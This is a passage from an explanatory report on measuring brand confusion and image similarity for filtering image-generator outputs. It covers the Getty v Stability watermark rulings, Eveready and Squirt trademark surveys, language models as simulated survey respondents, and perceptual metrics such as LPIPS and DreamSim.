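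The same arithmetic gives a rough bound of about 0.12 percent for Getty's 2,600 failed attempts, which covered two models, XL and 1.6, and did not use a random sample of prompts. The comparison with older models is more informative, because prompts designed to produce watermarks had worked on every older version Getty tried. Their failure on XL and 1.6 is good evidence that the rate had fallen. Separate experiments for Getty's abandoned copyright claim still produced one watermarked image from XL and three from 1.6, so the rate had not fallen to zero. The prompts for those images were captions, a reworded caption and one that contained the words "Getty Images", so the judge did not treat them as normal use.

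### Deciding the case without a probability

The judge wrote that she could reach "no determination as to the statistical probability" of a watermark on the basis of either side's experiments. Getty accepted that it had no case on likelihood.

Stability had better data, more than 243 million images that customers had made on DreamStudio, its website for using the models. Its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive, and Getty did not pursue the matter. The judge pointed out that Getty could have asked for a sample. If a random 300,000 of these images had contained no watermarks, the upper bound on the watermark rate would have been 0.001 percent, 75 times lower than the bound from the best reading of Stability's test. An operator who wants to count an output filter's misses needs the same kind of random sample.

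Getty could still win because Stability had not argued that the watermarks were too few to matter. For each version of the model, Getty had to show only that at least one UK user had probably received a watermark with the relevant name. Stability conceded that watermarks from versions 1.1 to 1.4 were "non-trivial", and the judge found that UK users of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 had received both Getty and iStock watermarks. For the version 2 models, she found only Getty watermarks. The image of two girls hugging helped Getty here because its prompt was simple and had apparently not been written to provoke a watermark.

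The judge found no evidence that any real user had received a watermark from XL or 1.6. Getty's staff and lawyers had searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord and found complaints about the earlier models but none about these two. Getty argued that people simply throw away spoiled pictures. The judge agreed that they usually do, but users had done the same with the earlier models and some had still complained. The lack of complaints is fair evidence that watermarks became less frequent, but it is little help in estimating how often they still appear, because nobody knows what share of users post about a watermark when they see one.

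### The average consumer

English trade mark law assesses a mark from the perspective of an *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed and careful. This consumer is a legal construct, not a statistical average. A court can find a likelihood of confusion even if many people would not be confused, as long as a "significant proportion" would be. The judge used this phrase throughout without giving a percentage.

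She divided the consumers into three groups by how they used the models. Some downloaded a model and ran it on their own computers, which takes technical skill. Others wrote code that sent prompts to Stability's servers. The third group used DreamStudio, which needs no special knowledge. Many people in the first two groups would understand that watermarks come from the training data, but a significant proportion of DreamStudio users would not. She thought all three groups would pay at least moderate attention to the images, since they had asked for them.

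Getty also wanted the judge to consider members of the public who see an image because somebody shows it to them, and who would probably know the least about image generators. She refused, because users have little reason to share a picture with a watermark across it, and the only users in evidence who had done so were pointing out the oddity. She therefore considered the perception of the person who typed the prompt. The answer might be different for an unrequested character or bottle that improves a picture, because users would be more likely to share the picture.

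The parties also disagreed about how much context the court should consider. Getty wanted only what was on the screen with the watermark. Stability wanted to include everything the user had seen earlier, such as the licence terms and the *model card*, a page that describes how a model works and what it is for. The judge included anything likely to be in the consumer's mind when they looked at the image. She thought that people who downloaded a model would have read the model card but often not the licence, which was dense and behind a link. DreamStudio users would have skimmed the terms and forgotten the details. Stability's name at the top of the DreamStudio page did not prevent confusion, because a user could know that Stability ran the site and still think that Getty was involved.

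### Who is responsible for an unrequested mark

A company infringes a trade mark only by using it in its own business. Stability argued that it supplied a tool and that users made the images. It relied on European rulings that Google does not use a trade mark when advertisers choose the mark as a search keyword, and that eBay does not use the marks on goods its customers list.

The High Court rejected this comparison, partly because the watermarks were unrequested. Users choose the prompt but have no control over the training data. Because they don't want watermarks or ask for them, the judge could not see how they controlled when one appeared. Stability had chosen the training data for version 2 onwards, and it could have removed more of the watermarked pictures. The judge did accept that a user who sets out to make an offending image might not hold Stability responsible for the result.

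The judge also mentioned the filters that Stability ran on its own servers to check prompts and finished images, which were part of the evidence that Stability had some control over what users received. A company that runs an output filter may therefore find it harder to argue that its users alone determine the results. But Stability would not have avoided responsibility by running no filter, because the judge also held it responsible for images from the version 2 models that people had downloaded and ran without its filters.

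### Which images infringed

Trade mark cases usually involve one sign that looks the same each time. The watermarks Stable Diffusion produced varied from nearly perfect copies to grey smudges, so the judge had to assess particular pictures. Getty had chosen four for the comparison.

| Picture | Source | Model | Watermark | Identical to Getty's mark? | Confusion likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
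| Spaceships | Getty's tests, with "vector art" | 1.2 | iStock, repeated across the picture | Yes | Yes |
| Dreaming | Real user, with "vector art" | Unknown | iStock | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese temple garden | Real user | 2.1 | Getty, apparently spelled "imaiges" | No | Yes |
| Barack Obama | Getty's tests, with a Getty caption | 2.1 | Getty, almost perfect | Disregarded | Disregarded |

Section 10(1) of the Trade Marks Act 1994 covers the use of an identical sign for identical goods or services. The owner does not have to prove confusion. A sign still counts as identical if its differences are so small that the average consumer may not notice them, such as the hyphen in "Web-Sphere", which a court ignored in an earlier case. The iStock watermarks met this standard, but the temple garden watermark did not because the judge thought people would notice the extra "i".

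Section 10(2) also covers similar signs, but only if they create a likelihood of confusion. The extra letter no longer helped Stability, because consumers rarely see a sign next to the real mark and so compare it with an imperfect memory. On that basis, the judge found the two highly similar. A filter that searched for the exact text "gettyimages" would have missed this picture, even though Getty's win for its main brand depends on it.

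The illegible photographer's name under the Getty watermark did not help Stability either. Genuine watermarks always include a legible name, but the judge doubted that users would remember this or care. Getty did concede that one blurred watermark, on a picture of an alien landscape, was too distorted to support a claim under section 10(1), and the judge said a mere "splodge" was unlikely to support any claim.

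The findings of infringement were therefore narrow. Stability infringed the iStock marks with version 1 models, but only where people used the models through Stability's own services, because university researchers had published the downloadable copies. It infringed the Getty Images mark with version 2.1. Version 1 had also produced Getty watermarks, but Getty made no submissions about particular examples until it had seen a draft of the judgment, and the judge refused to consider 17 more pictures at that stage. She did not decide whether the picture of the two girls infringed, but she said its composition looked merely off-centre, so consumers would not dismiss it as an obvious fake.

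### The evidence of confusion

The judge found that some DreamStudio users would think Getty had supplied the picture, and that users in all three groups might think Getty had licensed its photographs to Stability for training or had some other business link with it. Someone who knows that AI generated the picture can still make the second mistake, which is about affiliation.

The judge's main evidence from a real person was a message that the American user with the iStock watermarks sent to Getty in October 2022. The user asked whether it was legal to use the images and added, "How does Stable Diffusion go about licensing material from you?" When Getty replied that there was no affiliation, the user wrote, "I kind of assumed as much". Stability said this showed that the user had never been confused. The judge disagreed, because the user had been unsure enough to write to Getty and still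 wanted an explanation for the watermarks. Both readings seem possible. The message shows that a sensible person could wonder whether there was a licence, which is weaker than believing that there was one.

Most of the Reddit posts, by contrast, came from people who recognised Getty's watermark immediately and explained, usually correctly, that it was in the model's training data. They were not confused about who made the picture, although some might still have assumed that Getty had agreed to the training. People who discuss image generators on Reddit know more about them than the average DreamStudio user, so their posts are a poor guide to what that user would think.

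No consumer gave evidence about being confused by a watermark, and the judge cited no consumer survey in finding that confusion was likely. For ordinary goods and services, English law allows a judge to use common sense and experience to decide how consumers would react, and a lack of evidence of actual confusion is rarely decisive. The judge in this case noted that the October message matched her own impression. In an American case, a party might have shown the temple garden picture to one group of respondents and a version without the watermark to another, and compared their answers.

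The finding has legal authority but is a weak measure of confusion, because another judge could have formed a different impression of the same picture. Someone using the case to calibrate a filter would have three pictures labelled as confusing but no estimate of what percentage of people each one confuses.

### Harm to reputation

Section 10(3) protects marks with a reputation and does not require confusion. The sign must bring the mark to the consumer's mind, which is close to what this report calls recognition. Stability did not dispute that the sign did this. Getty also had to prove one of three kinds of injury, together with a change in consumers' economic behaviour or a serious likelihood of such a change.

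Getty first alleged dilution, arguing that the spread of imitation watermarks would weaken its marks. This depended on how widespread the watermarks were, which the judge did not know. A few watermarks had been enough under sections 10(1) and 10(2), but she could not infer from them that consumers had changed their behaviour. Getty had also suggested that people would use Stable Diffusion to avoid its licence fees, but the judge observed that anyone who tried this and got a watermark would have another picture they couldn't use.

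The second allegation was tarnishment, or harm to a mark's image. Getty's tests produced 19 watermarked pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus in various states of undress, from prompts such as "Miley Cyrus at American Music Awards, news photo". According to Stability, Getty made at least 1,000 pictures of her to get these 19. The judge accepted that such a picture could damage Getty if a real user received one unexpectedly, but nobody had reported this. She gave the lack of complaints more weight than she might have for ordinary pictures, because users would probably complain about unexpected pornography even if they would just delete a landscape spoiled by a watermark.

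Getty's third allegation was that Stability took unfair advantage of Getty's reputation. It failed because the watermarks made the images less useful, and Stability had tried to get rid of them.

### The appeals

*Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* (Fairhurst, 2026) reports that both companies asked to appeal against the findings they had lost. In December 2025 the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark finding, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. She allowed Getty to appeal on its remaining copyright claim, which she had dismissed because Stable Diffusion does not store copies of Getty's pictures. She gave her reasons in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, where she described the question of whether an AI model can be an "infringing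 copy" as novel and important.

Getty was due to argue that appeal before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns the model rather than the pictures it produces, so a win for Getty would not change the findings about watermarks and confusion.

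## Confusion as trademark surveys measure it

The judge in the Getty case judged for herself how consumers would react to the watermarks. In American trademark cases, either side can pay an expert to survey consumers instead, but many don't. Brown, Brison and Batista (2019), in *An Empirical Examination of Consumer Survey Use in Trademark Litigation*, examined 843 cases from 2007 to 2017 and concluded that litigants use surveys less often than earlier research suggests they should. Courts give surveys inconsistent weight, but some hold the lack of one against a trademark owner, especially a large company.

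Most confusion surveys follow one of two formats, Eveready or Squirt. Each takes its name from the lawsuit that made it well known.

### Eveready surveys show one item

Union Carbide sold Eveready batteries, flashlights and bulbs. In 1969 another company began importing lamps and small bulbs labelled "Ever-Ready", and Union Carbide sued. Interviewers for Union Carbide's lamp survey showed people the Ever-Ready lamp and asked who they thought put it out, why they thought so, and what other products the same company put out.

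Only 0.6 percent of respondents named Union Carbide, but 54.6 percent said that the same company made batteries or other Union Carbide products. Consumers can rely on a brand without knowing which company owns it, so the appeals court counted the "batteries" answers as confusion. In 1976 it overruled the trial judge, who had given the survey little weight.

In his history of both formats (The Trademark Reporter, 2023), retired trademark lawyer Jerre Swann prefers the Eveready format but thinks this first survey exaggerated the confusion. The name "Ever-Ready" makes people think of batteries, whoever made the lamp. Some respondents may have said "batteries" by reflex because they recognised a famous name, even if they were not mistaken about who made the lamp.

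*Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2023) describes the longer script that experts now use. Respondents first say who they think puts out the product, then whether that company is affiliated or connected with any other, and finally whether any other company approved or sponsored the product. They give a reason after each answer. The later questions can identify people who know that the famous company didn't make the product but think it licensed its name.

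Respondents in an Eveready survey have to supply the older brand from memory, so the format suits famous brands. If few people have heard of the older brand, the survey will show little confusion even when products with nearly identical names sit on the same shelf.

### Squirt surveys show both items

SquirtCo had sold a grapefruit soda called Squirt since the 1930s. In 1978, Seven-Up launched a lemonade called Quirst. Judge McMillian (1980) describes two surveys that SquirtCo commissioned in *Squirtco v. Seven-Up Company*. Interviewers asked women aged 25 and over whether they thought the same company or different companies put out the two drinks, and why.

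| City | Respondents | Same company | Different companies | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 152 women leaving department stores | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Phoenix | 476 women who had just bought soft drinks | 23% | 34% | 43% |

Quirst was not on sale in Chicago, so respondents there first heard radio advertisements for a disinfectant, a cheese and both drinks. Seven-Up complained that the either-or question encouraged guessing, and that shoppers choose drinks by sight while the surveys used only sound. It also objected to how the trial court counted the Phoenix answers. The court read people's reasons and counted 61 of the 110 who answered "same company" as confused, then added 53 who had answered "different companies" but whose reasons suggested confusion. The total, 114 of 476, was close to the original 23 percent, but nearly half of those 114 people had not been in the original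 count.

Seven-Up had also commissioned a study of what people bought. Interviewers in Phoenix asked shoppers who had used coupons for non-cola drinks to name, without looking, the brand they had just bought. Of the 70 who said Squirt, three (4.3 percent) had bought Quirst. That rate is much lower than the survey figures, but it measures a different mistake. A shopper who picks up the right bottle can still believe that one company makes both drinks, and trademark law covers that belief too.

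Experts have since added a "don't know" option, and they show more products so that the two brands stand out less. In a dispute over two barbecue sauces, one group of respondents first looked at Raging Bull sauce on a shelf with nine other products. They then saw Bull's-Eye sauce and four other products, one at a time, and said whether each was the same brand as something they had seen earlier, or came from the same company. A second group saw Texas Best in place of Raging Bull. The expert subtracted the second group's rate from the first group's and reported 26 percent confusion.

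The Squirt format suits less famous brands that shoppers would see close together. Giri and Herscovici (2023), in *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases*, note that the format is less appealing if the brands don't appear near each other in the market, because the survey then creates a comparison that shoppers would never make. Online shopping makes it harder to judge whether shoppers would see the brands together, since products from different shops can appear on the same page of search results.

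The survey format can greatly change the result. In one case that Swann describes, a Squirt survey found 36 percent confusion and an Eveready survey found 6.6 percent, and the court gave neither much weight. In another, the maker of Buffalo Trace bourbon sued over a wine with a buffalo on its label, and its expert's Squirt survey found 46 percent confusion. The winemaker's expert showed respondents a shelf of 13 bottles, including both brands, asked an open question about who made the wine, and found no confusion. The court preferred the second survey because it was closer to how people shop. A confusion rate therefore means little without a description of how respondents saw the items.

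### Whom to ask and how

Giri and Herscovici explain that respondents should usually be actual or potential customers of the newer brand, because they might buy its product by mistake. In *reverse confusion*, people wrongly think the older brand's products come from the newer company, so the respondents should be the older brand's customers. When the maker of Domino sugar sued Domino's Pizza, 71 percent of the respondents in its survey said the pizza company also made sugar. The court rejected the survey because the respondents were women who did their household's food shopping, not likely pizza customers.

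Courts also reject leading questions. When Universal sued Nintendo over the video game Donkey Kong, Universal's survey asked whether the makers of the King Kong films had approved the game. An appeals court said the question suggested its own answer. Some surveys have asked whether a company "had to get" permission to use a brand. One judge rejected that wording because it asks people what the law requires, although another judge in the same district had accepted it two years earlier.

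Even neutrally worded survey questions can mislead, because surveys don't tell respondents what "affiliation" or "connection" means in law. A lemon-lime drink from Poppi might remind somebody of Sprite, and that person could reasonably say there is a connection without being wrong about who makes either drink. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor, describes a project on this problem in *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception* (2026), a set of conference notes. She and two colleagues plan to teach respondents the legal meanings before asking the questions, and see how the answers change.

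### Controls and net confusion

Some respondents will name a famous brand whatever they see. To measure this, an expert shows a control group an item that should resemble the disputed one in everything except the disputed feature. *Net confusion* is the share of the test group who are confused minus the share of the control group who give the same answer.

In a survey about cooking sprays, respondents looked at photographs of six grocery products, including Pan-Lite, and then recalled the brands. Of those who named a cooking spray, 45 percent said they had seen PAM, the market leader, which was not in the photographs. When the expert replaced Pan-Lite with a spray from Mazola or Wesson, 7 percent still said PAM. Net confusion was therefore 38 percent.

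For a made-up example, suppose an expert shows a disputed product to 200 people and 52 of them are confused, while 16 of another 200 people give the same answer about the control. The rates are 26 percent and 8 percent, so

net confusion = 0.26 − 0.08 = 0.18, or 18 percent.

Each rate could be too high or too low by chance. The standard error of the difference combines the uncertainty of both groups:

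√(0.26 × 0.74 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 0.036.

The 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about 11 to 25 percent. This range accounts only for chance in who took part, not for errors from a leading question, the wrong respondents or a bad control.

A bad control can make the net confusion figure too low or too high. If the control keeps part of the disputed design, it will confuse people too, and subtracting its result will remove real confusion. If it looks nothing like the disputed product, it may attract fewer guesses, leaving the net figure too high.

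According to Beebe and colleagues, courts typically look for confusion among 20 to 25 percent of consumers, but some accept 15 percent. Swann would sometimes accept less than 10 percent from an Eveready survey, but admits that he has no case law or research to support this. Some of the older figures that courts still cite come from surveys without a control group, including the original Eveready and Squirt surveys, so comparing them directly with a modern net figure is misleading.

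The 18 percent in the example would satisfy some courts but not others, and its interval covers almost every level they have used. To narrow the interval to plus or minus three percentage points, the expert would need about 1,140 people in each group.

### A survey for an unrequested logo

Suppose a user asks an image generator for "a girl drinking a can of cola" and the can in the picture has Coca-Cola's logo. The brand is famous, so an Eveready survey would suit this case. If the concern is what users of the generator believe, as in the Getty case, the respondents should be people who use image generators. If a café has put the picture in an advertisement, the respondents should be the café's potential customers. Either group should see the picture in its normal setting, on the generator's page or in the full advertisement.

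The interviewer would ask:

1. Who do you think made or put out this picture?
2. Is that person or company affiliated or connected with any other company? If so, which?
3. Did any other company approve or sponsor the picture? If so, which?

Respondents would give a reason for each answer. Somebody who answers "Coca-Cola, because there's a Coke can in it" may believe that the company paid for the picture, or may just have recognised the can. The interviewer should leave the question of which brand of drink the picture shows until the end, because asking it earlier would make all the respondents think about brands.

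The control would be the same picture with an invented brand's logo on the can. The girl, the lighting and the background should stay the same, so the control can't just be another picture generated from the same prompt. The can should stay red if the complaint covers only the logo, but its red and white design should change too if the complaint also covers that. A blank can would be a poor control because respondents might take the missing logo as a sign that no drinks company was involved.

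Suppose 90 percent of the test group recognised Coca-Cola in a picture, but net confusion was only 5 percent. A filter for recognisable brands should flag the picture, while a filter for likely confusion should probably let it through.

The result would also apply to only one picture in one setting. The generator's next picture might show a larger logo or a garbled one. Measuring confusion for 500 pictures, with 400 respondents for each, would take 200,000 interviews, which is too expensive for labeling a large test set for a filter.

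### Checking surveys against brain activity

Critics say survey experts can produce whatever result their client wants. This is hard to prove because nobody knows the true level of confusion in a real case. Zhang, Good and colleagues (2023), in *From scanner to court*, therefore deliberately wrote biased surveys and compared the answers with brain activity. They studied visual similarity between products, which is often a major cause of confusion but is not confusion itself.

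The researchers imagined two lawsuits, one by Hershey, the maker of Reese's Peanut Butter Cups, and one by the maker of the detergent OxiClean. They also invented the accused products, Pieces and OxyClear. Each set had ten products: the original, a variant from the same manufacturer, four other real brands and four invented ones. The candies included Toffee Crisp, a British chocolate bar that was the subject of a real lawsuit by Hershey in 2014.

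They wrote three versions of an online survey about how similar the products looked to the original. One favoured the plaintiff and called infringing products "copycats". Another favoured the defendant and called companies that sue over trademarks "trademark bullies". The third was meant to be neutral. The versions also differed in less obvious ways, such as the criteria for judging similarity and the answer scale. The biases affected responses as intended. In the pro-plaintiff survey, Pieces and OxyClear scored far higher for similarity to the originals than any other product, but in the pro-defendant survey they scored about the same as other competitors.

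A separate group of 26 people looked at the products in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They didn't know the purpose of the study and only had to press a button when a picture was upside down. The researchers used *repetition suppression*, in which the brain responds less strongly to something it has just processed. The response to Reese's should therefore be weaker right after a similar-looking candy than right after a very different one.

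The researchers measured this suppression in the fusiform gyrus, part of the brain's system for recognising objects, and turned the results into an index of similarity to the original product. A score of 1 meant as much suppression as when the original followed itself, and 0 meant as much as for the competitor that produced the least. They then correlated the index with the answers to each survey. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

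| Survey | Correlation for candies | Correlation for cleaning products |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Pro-plaintiff | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Pro-defendant | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The neutral survey matched the brain data best. Each correlation comes from ten products at most, so the difference between 0.40 and 0.71 could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also measured the average squared distance between the survey scores and the index, and the neutral survey was significantly closer in both categories. They then repeated the surveys with new respondents and without the most obvious manipulations, such as "copycats" and "bullies". The neutral survey was still significantly closer, although the evidence was weaker in the comparison with the pro-plaintiff survey about candies.

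This is good evidence that wording can distort answers about similarity, and that a brain measure can detect some of the distortion. But respondents rated similarity from 1 to 7 in the neutral survey and could only say yes or no in the biased ones, so some of the neutral survey's advantage may come from its finer scale. Three of the researchers have also applied for a patent based on the findings.

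The results also support surveys, because ordinary people's answers to neutral questions agreed well with a measure that they could not easily manipulate. Zhang and colleagues suggest using brain scans to check surveys when two experts disagree, but not to replace them, because surveys are cheaper, can include more people and can ask directly about confusion. A court could instead ask for one neutral survey, but the researchers point out that there is no general standard for what makes a survey neutral.

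### Confident answers and guesses

Standard surveys count a wild guess the same as a firm belief. Beebe and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking people how sure they were of their answers.

For the Squirt format, they used two flavoured vodkas with pictures of lips on their bottles. One group answered the usual question and then rated their confidence, while another chose from a seven-point scale running from "definitely same company" to "definitely different companies". For the Eveready format, they repeated a survey about Winebud, a proposed wine brand. Anheuser-Busch, which makes Budweiser, had opposed the name, and its expert had found 24 percent confusion among 400 people. A tribunal at the US trademark office found the expert's survey convincing.

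| Survey | Respondents | Confused by the usual count | "Very likely" or "definitely" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirt, with follow-up question | 102 | 24.5% | 15.7% |
| Squirt, with seven-point scale | 99 | 35.4% | 19.2% |
| Eveready, with follow-up question | 1,034 | 17.7% | 3.7% |

In the Winebud survey, 183 people named Anheuser-Busch or one of its brands. Of these, 81 said they were just guessing, and only two said they were definitely right.

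A control group would have removed some of these guesses, but the researchers didn't use one because they were studying the effect of the confidence question. It probably wouldn't have removed most of the Winebud guesses. Showing a control group a name such as "Winejoy" would account for people who name Anheuser-Busch for any unfamiliar drink, but not for people who guessed Budweiser because they saw "bud". A careful survey would use both confidence ratings and subtraction of the control group's results, because they deal with different problems.

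Beebe and colleagues argue that courts should count only people who say their answer is "very likely" or "definitely" correct, because weak beliefs are less likely to affect what people buy. The argument for the usual count, which includes less confident answers, is that shoppers take little care over cheap products, and somebody who vaguely thinks Budweiser makes a wine might buy it for that reason. Beebe and colleagues would let trademark owners make this argument if the owners have evidence about how people shop for the product. That seems fair, because a confidence rating alone can't show what somebody would do in a shop.

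People who confuse two trademarks are sometimes confident in their answers. Coca-Cola submitted the first trademark survey presented to an American court, in a case decided in 1921. In that survey, 28 percent of respondents mistook "Chero-Cola" for "Coca-Cola" on a list they had seen earlier, and about 82 percent of those people were "absolutely certain". However, the survey tested memory for names, not beliefs about who made the drinks.

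Evidence from outside a survey can also support its results. Swann commissioned an Eveready survey for Harley-Davidson about a cruise company that used the name "Hogs on the High Seas". The survey suggested that 27 percent of motorcycle riders thought Harley promoted or approved the cruises. The cruise company's customers had often asked whether they needed to own a Harley to come along. Their questions show that the confusion existed outside the survey, though they don't confirm the 27 percent figure.

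Repeating a survey can give a very different result, however. Beebe and colleagues also repeated an expert's survey about whether people saw "Pretzel Crisps" as a brand name or an ordinary term for a snack. Only 27 percent of their respondents called it a brand, compared with 55 percent of the expert's. The two groups gave much more similar answers about six other snack names. Beebe and colleagues suspect that many people had no firm view about Pretzel Crisps, and that weak opinions change easily from one survey to the next.

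### Fact or legal judgment

The judge in the Bad Spaniels dispute first relied on a survey and later largely discounted it, which suggests that confusion is not simply a fact about consumers. If it were, a good survey would nearly settle a case.

Most American appeals courts treat likelihood of confusion as a question of fact and overturn a trial court's finding only if it is clearly wrong. In the Squirt case, McMillian wrote that the appeals judges might well have reached a different conclusion, but they upheld the finding because the evidence adequately supported it. A minority, including the Second Circuit in New York, treat the final decision as a question of law that depends on underlying facts.

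Tushnet's notes record a talk by Andrew Michaels about this disagreement. One argument for the minority view is that judges can compare a case with earlier ones, which makes decisions more predictable for businesses. Judges could also decide more cases without a trial, which might protect parodists from expensive lawsuits. The arguments against it are that a jury may better represent the community and that a trial court is better placed to judge witnesses and evidence of actual confusion.

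At the same conference, Thomas Reichert reported using a language model to read about 11,000 court opinions on confusion from 1970 to 2025. Two factors, how similar the trademarks are and how closely related the products are, predicted the result in 93.5 percent of cases. This might mean that surveys seldom change the outcome, but McKenna, another participant, objected that other evidence influences how similar a judge thinks two marks are. A survey could therefore affect a decision even if the written opinion appears to rest on similarity.

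A survey can estimate the share of café customers who believe that Coca-Cola approved a picture. Whether 18 percent is too many, whether a guess counts, and whether being reminded of a brand counts as seeing a "connection" are legal choices. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction about their brain index, which can show that one product looks more like Reese's than another does, but not how much similarity the law should allow.

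### Surveys in copyright cases

Copyright law also relies on an imagined person, the ordinary observer, but courts generally let a judge or jury decide how that person would react. Tushnet writes that many areas of law depend on how an audience understands something, but that only cases under the Lanham Act, the American trademark and false-advertising statute, use surveys. That is a slight exaggeration, since Zhang and colleagues mention surveys in obscenity cases. They also cite a copyright scholar who calls the way courts apply the ordinary observer test "artificial and disappointingly inaccurate".

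An Eveready or Squirt survey would not test for copyright infringement, because infringement doesn't depend on confusion. A website that sells copies of a photograph under the photographer's real name may infringe even if every buyer knows who took it. An expert could instead ask people how similar two pictures look, but their answers would probably reflect everything in the pictures, including ideas and common elements that copyright doesn't protect.

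### Language models as respondents

Surveying people about every generated picture would be slow and expensive. An alternative is to have a language model answer in their place, which companies are already testing in market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal et al., 2025) compared models' answers with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys about personal care products, in which people rated how likely they were to buy each product on a scale from 1 to 5.

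The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two older models, a picture describing each product and an imaginary consumer's details, such as age and income. When the researchers asked for a rating on a five-point scale, the models nearly always gave the safe answer of 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5. The researchers then asked for a short written answer instead and compared its embedding with those of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The closer the answer was to a statement, the more probability they assigned to that statement's rating.

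With this method, GPT-4o reached 90 percent of human test-retest reliability. This figure is a ratio of two correlations, not the share of questions GPT-4o answered as a person would. The researchers repeatedly split the people in each survey into two halves and calculated how well the average ratings from the two halves correlated across all the products. That correlation is the highest a model could reasonably achieve. If it were 0.80, for example, a model with a correlation of 0.72 would score 90 percent.

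This is an impressive result for ranking products, but Maier and colleagues did not test confusion. Courts look at the level of confusion, and 15 percent can lead to a different legal result from 25 percent. A model can rank products well and still get the levels wrong. When the models gave numbers directly, they reached about 80 percent of human reliability even though they nearly always answered 3. Conversely, when the researchers removed the consumers' personal details, Gemini's ratings had almost the same overall distribution as people's, but the model reached only 50 percent of human reliability because it was much worse at telling which products people preferred.

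Language models also contain information that many shoppers don't have. Beebe and colleagues excluded 30 people from the Winebud survey for not answering in good faith, including some who typed in the lawsuit's citation, apparently after looking up the name. A model's training data may cover the lawsuit, as well as brands that most people have never heard of. Telling the model to answer as a 45-year-old wine buyer won't necessarily keep that information from affecting its answers.

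A fair test would use new pictures, each with its own control, and put the same questions to people and to a model. The model would need to match people's net confusion for each picture, not just rank the pictures correctly. Until a model passes such a test, simulated respondents may help find unclear questions or choose which pictures to show people, but their answers are not evidence of how many people are confused.

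## Similarity as perceptual metrics measure it

Surveying people about every picture a generator makes would be too slow and expensive. A *perceptual metric* calculates a number for how different two images look, usually in a fraction of a second. The best-known metrics were trained on human judgments.

People struggle to give consistent similarity scores to single pairs of images, so researchers usually ask for comparisons. In a *two-alternative forced choice*, a person sees a reference image and two variants and picks the one that looks closer to the reference. The researchers then adjust the metric to give the smaller distance to the variant people picked.

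### How LPIPS learns from people

Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They cut 64 by 64 pixel squares from photographs and made two distorted versions of each, for example by blurring it or shifting its colours. They also included results from real image software, such as programs that remove blur from video. Online workers chose which of the two versions looked more like the original, making about 484,000 choices at about three seconds each. Researchers still test vision models on this dataset, as in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

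Blurring a photograph can change most of its pixels only slightly, so a pixel-by-pixel distance stays small even though anyone can see the blur. LPIPS instead compares *features* from a neural network that has already learned to classify photographs. The network processes an image in layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, and at each position a list of numbers, called channels, records how strongly various patterns are present there. The distance between a reference x and a variant x₀ is

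d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗₚ − y⁰ₗₚ)‖²

- l is a layer, and p is a position in its grid, which is Hₗ positions high and Wₗ wide.
- yₗₚ and y⁰ₗₚ are the channel values at that position for the reference and the variant, each scaled so that the list has length 1.
- wₗ contains one weight per channel, and ⊙ multiplies each channel's difference by its weight.
- ‖…‖² squares the weighted differences and adds them up.

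The formula averages these sums over all positions in a layer, then adds the layers together.

For a tiny example, take one layer with two positions and two channels. At one position, the reference has the values (0.6, 0.8), variant A has (1, 0) and variant B has (0, 1). At the other position, all three images have the same values, so the difference is zero. If both weights are 1, the distances are

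A: (0.4² + 0.8²) / 2 = 0.40

B: (0.6² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.20

and the metric puts B closer to the reference. Suppose most people picked A. Lowering the second channel's weight to 0.5 gives

A: (0.4² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.16

B: (0.6² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.185

so the metric now agrees with them. In the simplest version of LPIPS, training changes only these weights and leaves the original network alone. One of the networks the researchers used, VGG, has 1,472 of them. A small additional network turns each pair of distances into a prediction of how people voted, and training reduces the errors in those predictions.

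The researchers scored each metric by how often it agreed with an individual person's choice. If four of five people prefer A, a metric that picks A scores 80 percent. Two people drawn at random from a population with that split would agree only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a metric can in principle score higher than people do. Across six test sets, people agreed with each other 73.9 percent of the time. The versions of LPIPS scored between 69.2 and 70.2 percent, compared with 63.2 percent for pixel distance and 50 percent for guessing. The same networks scored 67.0 to 68.9 percent before they were trained on the human choices. Most of the improvement over pixel distance therefore came from learning to classify photographs, and the human judgments added only about one or two points.

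### What DreamSim, CLIP and copy detection capture

A 64-pixel square is too small to show a character's pose or the layout of a scene. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) therefore used whole images in *DreamSim*. They generated 100,000 sets of three images with Stable Diffusion, each set from one short prompt, and asked people which of two images in a set was closer to the third, the reference. They collected votes in up to ten rounds and dropped a set once its votes disagreed. The final dataset contains 20,019 sets, each with at least six matching votes.

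DreamSim joins the embeddings of three existing networks, including CLIP, into one list f(x) and calculates the cosine distance between two images:

D(x, x₀) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x₀)).

Training adjusts the three networks until the variant people chose is closer than the other by at least 0.05. Together, the trained networks matched people's choices on 96.2 percent of the test sets, compared with 90.8 percent without this training.

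DreamSim's 96 percent is not directly comparable with LPIPS's 70 percent, because Fu and colleagues kept only cases on which everyone agreed. They wanted quick, automatic judgments that all observers share, which is sensible for a study of perception. But a filter also has to handle pictures people disagree about, and those may matter most in a dispute.

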